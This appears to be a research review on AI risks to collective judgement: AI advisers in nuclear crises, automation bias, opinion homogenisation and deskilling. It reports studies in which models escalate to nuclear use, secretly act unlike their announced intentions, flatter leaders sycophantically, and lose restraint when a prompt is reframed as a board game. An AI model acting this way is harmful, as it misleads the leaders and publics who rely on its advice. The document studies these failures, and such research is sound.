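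An AI adviser is poorly calibrated if how confident it sounds doesn't match how often it is right. This does the most harm when the president is judging a rival's intent. Suppose the chance of an attack is 10%, and a satellite then photographs fuel trucks near the border, which are three times as likely to be there if an attack is coming as if it isn't. The odds rise from 1:9 to 3:9, a probability of 25%. An adviser that treats the trucks as ten times as likely would put the odds at 10:9, or about 53%. The president would then think war is more likely than not and might strike first. The remedy is to record many forecasts and check how often the predicted events happened, but nuclear crises are so rare that most of the record would have to come from less serious events.

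An AI adviser biased towards escalation might list four military responses and one diplomatic one, or describe every concession as a humiliation. It would push a cautious president and an aggressive one in the same direction. Comparing its advice with that of experienced officials who have the same facts could reveal the bias, provided the officials don't share it. Sycophancy can also hide the bias, because an adviser that favours escalation may still tell a cautious president to wait if that is what the president wants to hear.

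### AI in simulated nuclear crises

Researchers have mostly looked for a bias towards escalation. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes wargames in which AI models led invented countries. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played once against a copy of itself. Every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from complete surrender to full-scale nuclear war.

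In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. 76% of the games reached threats of a strategic attack, the kind that could destroy a country. Full-scale nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. The other two times, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser nuclear action, which the game's random accidents escalated to full-scale war. The models could make eight kinds of concession, from a token gesture to surrender, but never made any, even when losing.

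GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when games had a deadline. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline, usually because it held back while its opponent escalated, but it won six of the eight games with a deadline. In one of those wins, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 of 12 and took GPT-5.2's restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won. A government that had tested GPT-5.2 only in games without deadlines would have greatly overestimated its caution.

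These games also contain some evidence about calibration. GPT-5.2 tended to underestimate how aggressive its rivals would be. An adviser's admission that it might be wrong is also little use if its recommendation stays the same. In one game, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and escalated sharply on the same turn.

Payne's rules encouraged escalation, however. Each turn, the side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a side that gained enough won the game. The rules counted territory and military strength but not civilian deaths. Some scenarios also included a warning that the model's opportunity might not come again. A model that escalated was therefore partly playing to win. Also, 21 games are too few to measure the differences between models precisely.

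In a test without scoring, Jensen and colleagues found that models made nuclear choices much less often than in Payne's games. They gave eight models 151 crises and policy problems written by experts, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crises that could escalate, the models chose a nuclear threat or attack in 8% to 23% of answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these were threats, and no model chose an attack in more than 1.9% of its answers. The large difference from Payne's results suggests that the rules of a simulation matter at least as much as the model.

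The answers were also unstable. Jensen and colleagues asked each model every question five times, with the options in random order, and the model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the escalation questions. A leader who asks once would not know that asking again might have produced different advice. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, even though the researchers had changed only the country's name. This may be a prejudice or a reasonable guess about North Korea's position, and the test can't be used to determine which.

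The language an AI system reasons in can change its advice. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a country that could destroy its opponent without any risk of retaliation. When the country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40% of runs when prompted in English and in none when prompted in Japanese. In the same crisis, adding an instruction to reason in English to the English prompt raised the launch rate from 40% to 93%, while adding an instruction to reason in Japanese gave a rate of 37%.

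Four other models recommended a launch in at least 83% of runs in every scenario and language. But Touchent presented the task as a board game, told the models that their leaders expected to win and never mentioned civilians. He did this partly because several models refused to answer when he asked directly about using nuclear weapons. The results are good evidence that small changes in wording can remove a model's restraint, but we can't infer much from them about what a model would recommend to a real president.

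### What simulations cannot show

A model may respond to a simulation as it would to a strategy game or a thriller, because the stakes aren't real. Human players in wargames don't face real stakes either, so the most useful studies compare models with people. Lamparth and colleagues made this comparison in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, the study shows that AI responses can be more aggressive than those of national security experts. The nuclear wargames can't be compared with a real record, because no country has used nuclear weapons in a crisis between nuclear powers.

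Payne's models also played the leaders. A real president would hear from generals, diplomats and allies as well as an AI system, and could ignore all of them. None of these simulations measured whether AI flatters a human leader, because none included one. Researchers could run a better experiment by giving teams of officials the same crisis, randomly assigning them an AI adviser, a human adviser or none, and comparing their decisions. They could also tell the AI what each team's leader wanted to do and see whether its advice changed.

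### When people defer to AI

Bad advice is harmless if the person who receives it notices the mistake. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested whether people do, using 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or an enemy's. Usually an AI system or a human analyst then gave an opinion, which was randomly right or wrong, and participants could change their answer.

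Participants with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after about 20% of AI recommendations. The rate rose to 25% for people who knew a little more and fell to 16% for those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn think the rate rose because a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do. A leader who has used a chatbot for a few months may be in this position.

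Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They estimate that when the AI was wrong and participants could have seen this for themselves, cadets followed it about 8% of the time, compared with 18% for members of the public of similar age and education. This difference is encouraging and may be due to training, but the public took the test three years earlier, and the cadets were volunteers who might differ in other ways.

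Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, although the "tested" advisers were no more accurate than the others. Kahn and colleagues treat this response as a sign of good judgement, which it would be if the description were reliable. A company's assurance that its system has passed many tests could similarly lead people to trust the system more than they should.

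Identifying an aircraft is also much simpler than judging a rival's intentions. The AI in these experiments gave a one-word answer, while a chatbot can give reasons and reply to objections. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more errors by over-relying on automation when it was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied. Leaders could therefore find it hardest to question a mistake by an AI adviser that has been right for years.

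Simply telling officers to trust AI less would prevent some disasters and cause others, because ignoring a machine can be as deadly as trusting it. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's computer system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected this under extreme stress. In 2003, errors in the automated systems of Patriot missile batteries, and crews' habit of relying on them, contributed to two accidents that killed three people.

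### Whether AI is better than a frightened subordinate

The best argument for AI advisers is that human advisers also flatter leaders, often out of fear, as Mao's and Stalin's officials did. An AI system has no career or family to protect and can't be executed. It can also read every report instead of a summary that several nervous officials have softened.

But an AI system can learn to flatter without fearing anyone, because training rewards answers that people like. Officials with careers to protect also choose which model to buy and what information to give it, and a ruler who dislikes its answers can demand a more agreeable one. If Mao had given an AI system his officials' inflated harvest figures, it would have calculated an enormous surplus, and he might have trusted the result more because it came from a machine.

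AI advice would be better than a frightened subordinate's if the system had evidence that the leader's subordinates couldn't falsify, such as satellite images of the fields. The system should give its assessment before it is given the leader's view. Kristersson's habit of asking whether to think the opposite is an easy partial substitute, though a sycophantic system may produce arguments for the opposite view just as readily. Other officials should see the same advice and be able to challenge it, and someone the leader can't fire should keep a record of the system's forecasts.

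These conditions are easier to meet in a democracy with independent officials than in a dictatorship, though dictatorships need honest advice more. AI will probably improve advice most for leaders who already welcome criticism. A ruler who punishes people for bringing bad news is unlikely to tolerate an AI that brings it, or the engineers who maintain that AI.

### Rival governments with similar advisers

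If two rival governments consult the same AI model, they may make the same mistake at the same time. Suppose each side's adviser has a 10% chance of mistaking the other's defensive preparations for an attack. Both advisers would make this mistake 1% of the time if their errors were independent, but 10% of the time if they always erred together. This matters because when only one side is mistaken, the other may stay calm long enough to explain itself.

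Using the same AI adviser could also help rival governments. Before a military exercise, one government could ask the adviser how the exercise would look to the other side, and get the same answer its rival would get. But that government could also test thousands of bluffs on its rival's adviser and use the one that worked best.

Payne's games between copies of the same model ended very differently. Two copies of Claude reached the nuclear stage by turn 4 and finished by turn 7, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns and never went beyond nuclear signalling, such as putting forces on alert. Giving both sides the same adviser therefore doesn't guarantee either peace or war. Each model played itself only once, and the scenarios were different, so we can't tell whether the model or the scenario caused the difference.

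For now, governments that chose different models would get noticeably different advice on some questions. Jensen and colleagues found statistically significant differences between 27 of the 28 possible pairs of models when they asked about escalation, but none when they asked whether a country should build nuclear weapons. Rivals that buy their AI from different companies could therefore still get much the same answer to one of the most important questions they face.

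## How AI makes opinions more alike

Millions of people who get their ideas and advice from a handful of AI models may make the same mistakes, just as rival governments might if they used the same AI adviser. People's wording, ideas and beliefs could all become more alike, and each of these changes would have different consequences.

### Wording, ideas and beliefs

Suppose ten doctors investigate an outbreak of liver failure and all use AI to write their reports. The reports may share a tone and many phrases but blame ten different causes, in which case only the wording has become more alike. If the AI also suggests what to look for, all ten may test for the same three poisons and never check the flour, so their ideas have narrowed too. If all ten conclude that the flour is safe, their beliefs have also narrowed.

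Groups find their mistakes when some members think of something the others missed or doubt what the others believe. AI directly threatens this only when it makes people's ideas and beliefs more alike. Making their wording more alike can do indirect harm, because readers use style to judge what a writer thinks. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) studied how AI distorts these judgments, with 2,939 people who wrote about their political opinions with and without AI.

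Many studies measure how similar texts are by using software to turn each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Comparing the lists gives a similarity score that reflects both wording and ideas, so it is hard to tell which has become more alike.

### Stories and chatbot answers

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports an experiment in which 293 people each wrote an eight-sentence story. Some worked alone, some could ask GPT-4 for one idea, and others could ask for up to five. Another 600 people, who didn't know which writers had been offered help, rated the stories by writers with access to AI as more novel and enjoyable, and the least creative writers gained most. But these stories were also more like each other, by about a tenth of the range of similarity scores among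 stories written without AI.

Using several models might restore variety, but only if the models differ. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) compared 25 models' answers to 100 open-ended requests, with 50 answers per model to each request. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8, where 1 means identical. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

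Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) that these scores exaggerate the problem. Two answers to the same request share a subject and often a format, so they look similar even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20–32% of answer pairs with different ideas still scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so part of the effect remains. In a new test of 15 models, about 80% of answers still compared time to a river. However, time was one of the least varied of 12 subjects, and changing the prompt reliably produced more variety.

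Neither study gave people the same requests, and many people would also compare time to a river. The results therefore can't show whether the models' ideas are less varied than their users'.

### Scientific peer reviews

Peer review is a better test because it relies on several experts finding different problems in the same paper. *Twice-Told Critiques* (Gusev, 2026) used an AI model to list the criticisms in real reviews and match those that described the same problem. It defined overlap as the number of problems two reviews share, divided by the number in the shorter list. At ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, average overlap rose from 12.0% in reviews for the 2026 meeting to 21.3% in reviews for the 2027 meeting. Reviews contained about as many criticisms as before, but a third review added, on average, 5.46 problems that the first two had not raised, down from 6.12.

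AI use probably explains part of this change. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports that a detector labelled 21% of the 75,800 reviews for the 2026 meeting as AI-generated. Using a different detector, Gusev found that pairs of flagged reviews overlapped 4.5 percentage points more than pairs of unflagged reviews of the same paper. Similar phrasing can't explain most of that gap, because overlap rose by less than one percentage point when he had an AI model reword old human reviews without changing their substance. But overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%, and the detector can't show whether their writers had used AI for ideas.

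The study's results call for caution, because AI systems matched the criticisms and also wrote the study's code and text under human supervision. The detector flagged about 40% of human reviews that AI had only polished, and reviewers who use AI may differ from those who don't. Some overlap is also desirable, since two careful reviewers should both notice a glaring flaw. Gusev cites a randomised trial at another conference, ICML, in which allowing limited AI use barely changed scores and decisions. So there is some evidence that reviewers' ideas are narrowing, but not that conferences are accepting worse papers as a result.

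### Writing help that changes the writer's mind

AI can also change people's beliefs while helping them write. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI assistant set up to favour one side, which changed both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* found the same effect on attitudes in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people, who wrote about subjects such as the death penalty.

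*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, 2026) offers an explanation based on 1,291 writing sessions and 19 interviews. Writers spent much of their effort reading the AI's suggestions and deciding whether to accept them, which left less for developing their own ideas. They did not notice the AI's influence, and felt in full control because they could always edit the text.

Researchers deliberately biased the assistants in the three experiments on attitudes, so the results don't show how far ordinary assistants move people. But they show how beliefs could converge without any argument if millions of people use assistants that lean the same way. If different groups use assistants with opposite leanings, the same process would make their beliefs diverge.

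### How many independent judgements a group is worth

People who form their opinions separately tend to make different mistakes, which partly cancel out when a group combines its judgements. Correlation, written ρ, measures how closely their errors go together. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if everyone makes exactly the same error. If n people have an average correlation of ρ, the number of independent judgements they are worth is:

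n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces this formula to the statistician Leslie Kish. For 1,000 people with a correlation of only 0.1, it gives 1,000 divided by 100.9, or about 10.

Suppose these 1,000 people estimate the number of cases in an epidemic, and each is typically off by 30%. If their errors were independent, the average of their estimates would typically be off by about 1%. If their errors had a correlation of 0.1, it would be off by almost 10%. Asking a million people would hardly help, because their shared error doesn't cancel out. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) describes the same limit for panels of AI judges.

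A shared error is hard to catch even when many people look for it. If 1,000 people who relied on the same AI agree that a preservative is safe, their agreement may be only slightly stronger evidence than that of ten people who investigated separately.

*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) shows how correlation between advisers hides mistakes. Fourteen independent advisers who are each right 70% of the time would all be wrong on about one in 20 million questions. In a simulation with strongly correlated advisers, all fourteen were wrong on about 1.5% of questions. At least two advisers disagreed with the rest on only 63% of questions, compared with 95% for independent advisers, so a user would get fewer warnings of a possible mistake.

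Real AI systems can be even more alike. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine AI judges was equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), while nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. Choosing models from different families helps somewhat. *SynthAVE* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families.

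The errors of people who consult AI are probably less alike than those of the AI systems themselves, because people also have their own knowledge. People's errors were already correlated before AI, since many of them went to similar schools and read the same newspapers, so AI's effect depends on how much correlation it adds. If AI raised the correlation among 1,000 people from 0.1 to 0.2, averaging their judgements would be about as accurate as averaging five independent ones, instead of ten. AI could make up for this by making individuals more accurate, but each person's typical error would have to fall by about 29%.

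### The feedback loop between people and models

Homogenisation could reinforce itself, because people learn from models and companies train models on what people write. A model learns common views from its training data and repeats them more often than rare ones. People who consult it adopt some of what they read. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, for example, people judged whether a set of faces looked more happy or more sad, and when an AI disagreed with them they changed their answer about a third of the time. People then express their new views in posts and reports, sometimes with the model's help. The next model learns from this material, in which the common views are now more common.

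Suppose 10% of people hold a rare view, and a model always expresses it half as often as people do. If the population's views move halfway towards the model's in each round, the share falls to 7.5% after one round, 5.6% after two and 0.6% after ten. If the rare view was correct, almost nobody is left to point out the majority's mistake. The share would fall faster if people also put less effort into learning for themselves.

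Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, predict that such a loop can end in lock-in, a state in which a false belief dominates and has become very hard to reverse. In their mathematical model, people observe the world for themselves and share their conclusions with an AI system, which combines them and reports the result to everyone. People treat this report as independent evidence even though it already contains their own opinions. They count the same evidence again in every round and grow more confident than they should. The group is certain to settle on a false belief if:

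number of people × weight the AI gives each person × weight each person gives the AI > 1

A weight of 1 means treating someone else's belief as equal to one's own. With 100 people, the group crosses the threshold if both weights are just above 0.1. Below the threshold, the group eventually finds the truth. A large society won't necessarily cross the threshold, because people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. The model also leaves out fact-checking and anything AI learns independently of people, both of which work against lock-in.

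Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which a small AI model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played 100 people with opinions on four questions debated on Reddit, such as whether population decline is a good thing. The simulated people repeatedly consulted an authority, played by the same model, which summarised everyone's opinions. On all four questions, the group moved close to one extreme. But copies of one model may agree more readily than real people would. The simulated people also believed the authority was an expert, and they received no new evidence that could have changed their minds.

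Their evidence from real use is mixed. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages, using 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of ChatGPT over about a year. Variety fell over time in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5. However, the trend turned downwards at all three switches to a newer version that had enough data to test for a change. Among the heaviest users, new versions were also linked to less variety on all six measures, though only two of the results were statistically significant.

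The mathematics shows that lock-in could happen if people keep mistaking their own opinions, repeated back to them, for new evidence. The usage data are only weak evidence that it has begun, because something else may have changed at those dates and what people type into a chatbot isn't a reliable record of what they believe.

### Whether AI will unite or divide opinion

Many researchers expect AI to split society into hostile camps because it can adapt to each group or user. Qiu and colleagues reply that personalisation only replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones, where people can still get stuck in false beliefs. But society would then have many different errors rather than a single shared one.

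There is some evidence that AI models could split along party lines. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) draws on an experiment in which 1,884 Americans chose between AI systems. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, even when accurate answers earned them money. The researchers then trained two copies of each model they tested on simulated feedback, 90% from Democrats for one copy and 90% from Republicans for the other. The two copies gave different answers to 12–41% of new questions that divide the parties, depending on the model.

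The test was deliberately extreme. With much weaker training, two of the models differed on only 3–4% of questions. Companies could also limit the split by combining feedback from all users, which in a small test reduced the difference between the copies from 32% to 4%.

Other evidence suggests that AI makes people's choices more alike. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people decisions about matters such as investing and sharing money. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then talked with a chatbot before choosing. The chatbot was sycophantic and offered 63% more arguments for a user's leaning than against it. Even so, it moved the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, a fairly small effect. Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened this effect. The chatbot also made people slightly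 more accurate on tasks with a correct answer. In the researchers' survey of 249 experts, 82% predicted that the chatbot would make people's choices less alike.

Conlon and Schwardmann gave people with opposite leanings the same chatbot for decisions that mostly had little to do with party loyalty, whereas Törnberg and colleagues studied what happens when political groups use different models. AI may therefore make people's opinions more alike on most subjects and divide them on a few partisan ones.

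Uniformity would probably be worse for catching errors than a split into two camps. If the judgements of 1,000 people have a correlation of 0.2 with each other, they are worth about five independent judgements. If the same people form two camps of 500, with that correlation inside each camp and none between them, each camp is worth about five independent judgements and the whole society about ten. But society benefits from the extra judgements only if the camps listen to each other.

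Researchers could test which effect is stronger by randomly giving several thousand people a shared model, a personalised one or none, then following them for a few years. They would need to measure the variety of opinion within each political group separately from the distance between groups. If a shared model reduced both, that would support the prediction of uniformity. If personalised models reduced variety within groups while the groups moved apart, that would support the prediction of fragmentation. The study should include some questions with known answers, so that researchers can tell when people are converging on the truth, which is usually a gain.

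It would also help if AI companies disclosed which users' ratings they use to train each model, and how often a model changes its answer when it has information about the user's politics. Törnberg and colleagues also propose a blind test of whether people prefer the model trained on their own party's feedback. If they don't, differences between models would be much less likely to grow by themselves.

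## Dependence on AI answers and the decline of human knowledge

People who turn to AI for every answer may become worse at finding answers themselves. This hardly matters as long as the AI is available and right. Experiments show that people do worse on problems just after they lose AI help. It is much less certain that these losses last, or that together they reduce what society knows.

### Problem-solving after AI help ends

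*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. In each, some participants worked through practice problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, while a control group did the same problems without AI. GPT-5 had the solutions in advance, so participants could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave both groups the same three final problems, which participants could skip.

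| Task | People analysed | Solved (AI group / control) | Skipped (AI group / control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three practice problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass by copying the AI's answers. Exclusions removed 43 of 163 people from the control group and only 6 of 191 from the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers screened everyone with a short test before the practice began, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The difference in how often the groups skipped problems in that experiment could easily be due to chance.

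How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. People chose how to use the AI, so other differences between them could explain the gap, although they had done about equally well on the pretest. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern with logic puzzles, where later performance depended more on how much people kept reasoning for themselves than on how often they asked for help. According to *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), assistants that withhold the answer can prevent the loss of skill, but earlier research has not shown that they improve people's skills more than practice without AI does.

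These sessions lasted about 15 minutes, the final problems came immediately afterwards, and correct answers earned no extra money. The results are good evidence that copying answers teaches people less than working them out, but they don't show that anyone permanently lost an ability.

In *AI Tools in Society* (2025), Michael Gerlich found that people who used AI more tended to hand more of their thinking to it and to score lower on critical thinking. But he surveyed them only once. People who dislike hard thinking may use AI more, or age and education may affect both AI use and critical thinking. We can't tell whether their critical thinking got worse without a measurement from before they started using AI. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) makes the same point about this kind of evidence.

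### Doctors who lose AI help

The best-known evidence that professionals lose skills they already had comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres introduced AI that highlights possible growths at the end of 2021. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations that doctors did without AI before and after that date. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (HMP Global Learning Network). The researchers had expected experienced doctors to be less affected, but the fall was larger in centres that had started with higher detection rates (The Hospitalist). The study can't rule out that another change caused the fall, such as a different mix of patients or a change in the doctors' workload.

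*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a later Norwegian trial, found no such loss. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI, and counted the examinations in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
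|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly better or worse after AI than before it, and the margins of error rule out a fall as large as the Polish one, at least for polyps of this size. But AI never improved the experienced doctors' results, so they may have relied on it too little to lose any skill. Some of the inexperienced doctors also did only a few examinations in the last phase.

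Aviation has a longer record with automation. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites research finding that automation left pilots' manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. Those are the skills a pilot needs most when the automation fails.

Patients can be better off even if doctors lose some skill, as long as the AI keeps working. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women in which AI-supported breast screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000, compared with 5.0 for standard screening.

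### How private learning sustains shared knowledge

AI could reduce what society knows even if it improves every individual decision. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how this could happen.

A doctor needs general knowledge of how a disease works and specific knowledge of her patient. When she studies a difficult case, she learns about both. Her main reward is that this patient recovers, while the general lesson mostly helps other doctors and their future patients. Because she gets little of that wider benefit, she studies less than would be best for everyone, even without AI. If AI gives her accurate advice about the patient, she has less reason to study the case. She still treats this patient well but contributes less to what the next generation of doctors will know.

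In the simplest version of the model, a decision succeeds only if the person is right about both the general question and their own situation:

Chance of success = G(X) × G(Y)

X is the community's general knowledge and Y is the person's knowledge of their own situation. G converts an amount of knowledge into the chance of being right, so that 1 unit gives 68% and 2 units give 84%. Leaving out constants that only set the units, three more equations complete the model:

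Y = Y₀ + e + A

e = (G(X) × g(Y))^ε

X in the next period = 1 / (D + 1 / (X + N × e))

In the first equation, Y₀ is what people know about their situation without trying, e is their effort and A is the accuracy of the AI's advice. The second equation gives how much effort people choose to make. The reward for effort is larger when general knowledge is good, and smaller when people already know a lot about their situation, because g(Y), the benefit of knowing slightly more, shrinks as Y grows. The exponent ε, the elasticity of effort, measures how strongly people respond to that reward. In the last equation, N measures how widely people pool what they learn, and D measures how quickly changes in the world make old knowledge out of date.

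Suppose Y₀ is 1, ε is 5, N is 10,000 and D is 0.2. Without AI, general knowledge settles at about 3.2. Introducing an AI system with an accuracy of 1 cuts the reward for effort by 57%, and people respond by reducing their effort by almost 99%.

| Period | Right about the general question | Right about their own situation | Right about both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 93% | 68% | 63% |
| 1st with AI | 93% | 84% | 78% |
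| 2nd | 84% | 84% | 71% |
| 3rd | 77% | 84% | 65% |
| 4th | 71% | 84% | 60% |
| 11th | 50% | 84% | 43% |

The first people to use the AI benefit greatly. By the fourth period, people make worse decisions than they did before AI, even though its advice is as accurate as ever. General knowledge keeps falling towards zero. Nobody in the model is irrational or misinformed. Each person reasonably saves effort, but this harms people who come later.

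### When shared knowledge collapses

General knowledge is certain to collapse to zero only if two conditions hold. First, effort must respond strongly to reward, with ε above 4. At exactly 4, a 10% cut in the reward for effort would reduce effort by about a third. If ε is lower, AI still reduces general knowledge, but the stock settles above zero. The MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) suggests that professions with mandatory training are closer to this milder case, because their members have to learn even if AI makes learning less worthwhile.

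Second, the AI's accuracy must exceed a threshold. In the example, AI crosses it when it raises people's chance of being right about their own situation from 68% to about 76%. Below the threshold, a community that starts with enough general knowledge settles at a level above zero, which is lower the more accurate the AI is. A community that starts with very little loses it all. Above the threshold, every community ends at zero. Acemoglu and colleagues don't estimate the elasticity or the threshold from data, so the model shows that a collapse is possible but not how likely it is.

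In the model, better pooling of what people learn always helps. It makes each person's effort more useful to others, and the larger stock of general knowledge gives everyone more reason to learn. But better pooling raises the threshold slowly. In the example, doubling N raises it only from 76% to 79%.

### Stack Overflow and Wikipedia

Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, pools knowledge in this way. A programmer who fixes a rare fault benefits mostly from the fix itself, while the written explanation mainly helps strangers. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024), whom Acemoglu and colleagues cite, estimated that activity on the site fell by about 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release, compared with similar forums whose users had less access to ChatGPT or less use for it. Lyu and colleagues (2025) found that Wikipedia articles on subjects ChatGPT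 covered well lost more readers and edits than other articles. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that human page views had fallen by roughly 8% in a year, and attributed this partly to AI.

In July 2026 the MIT Stone Center described the declines at both sites as only "suggestive" evidence that AI has hindered collective knowledge-building. An unposted question is no loss if the site already has the answer, so the greater concern is new problems. If a programmer solves one in a private chat, other programmers can't find the solution or point out that it is wrong. To measure the loss, researchers would need to count how many new problems still get a correct public answer, which total visits and posts don't show.

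### Other sources of knowledge

People also learn out of curiosity, professional pride or a wish to teach. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model leaves such people out. Everyone in it lives for one period and makes the same choice, whereas real generations overlap. Robbins compares experienced experts to grandmothers, who pass on what they know for the sake of those who depend on them. AI advice doesn't remove that reason, and even a few such people would stop general knowledge from reaching zero.

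AI may also produce new knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues extend the model so that AI-generated data adds a fixed amount to general knowledge each period. General knowledge then never falls to zero, but more accurate personal advice still reduces it. They expect such data to be most useful where a computer can check the results, as in games and formal proofs. In other subjects, AI systems that learn from their own unchecked output may get worse.

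Robbins points out that both sources of knowledge have the same effect in the equations, so we can add either to the example. If the added source supplies 1% of what people contributed before AI, people eventually make good decisions 45% of the time, far below the original 63%. If it supplies 10%, the figure is 65%, slightly better than without AI. A small source is therefore enough to keep knowledge from reaching zero, but how well people decide depends on how much knowledge comes from sources that AI advice doesn't discourage.

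In many fields the answer is probably well above 10% today, since universities, laboratories and statistics offices pay people to produce general knowledge. But today's experts learned as beginners by doing simple work. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a model by the economist Enrique Ide in which automating entry-level tasks interrupts how experts pass practical knowledge to novices. The supply of experts could therefore look healthy for decades and then shrink as they retire.

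### A moratorium followed by a cap

Acemoglu and colleagues derive a two-phase remedy from the model. A regulator first suspends personalised AI advice until people have rebuilt enough general knowledge, then allows it again with a permanent limit on its accuracy. The regulator could enforce the limit by adding random errors to the advice. If general knowledge is still high enough, the suspension is unnecessary.

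In the example, a moratorium starting in the 11th period would immediately lower the share of good decisions from 43% to 34%, because people would lose the advice before they had relearned anything. They would be better off by the third period of the moratorium and almost back to the original 63% by the seventh. A government would find this hard to defend to the first people affected, especially any patients who had deliberately been given worse treatment. The best permanent cap would also leave AI nearly useless, raising people's accuracy about their own situation from 68% to only about 69%. That result depends on how strongly people in the example cut their effort, which no one has measured.

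Pooling knowledge better is a safer policy because it helps whether or not a collapse is near. A government could pay experts to publish and check solutions, or require companies to share what their AI systems learn from users after removing private details. In *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*, Fetzer also favours public institutions that reward checking. He thinks the problem is worse than the model implies, because markets pay well for predictions about individuals but poorly for verifying general claims.

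### From lost skill to mass death

The loss of human skills becomes dangerous if the AI people rely on suddenly stops working, or if it makes a mistake that no one can recognise any more. The loss does not cause deaths while the AI works well.

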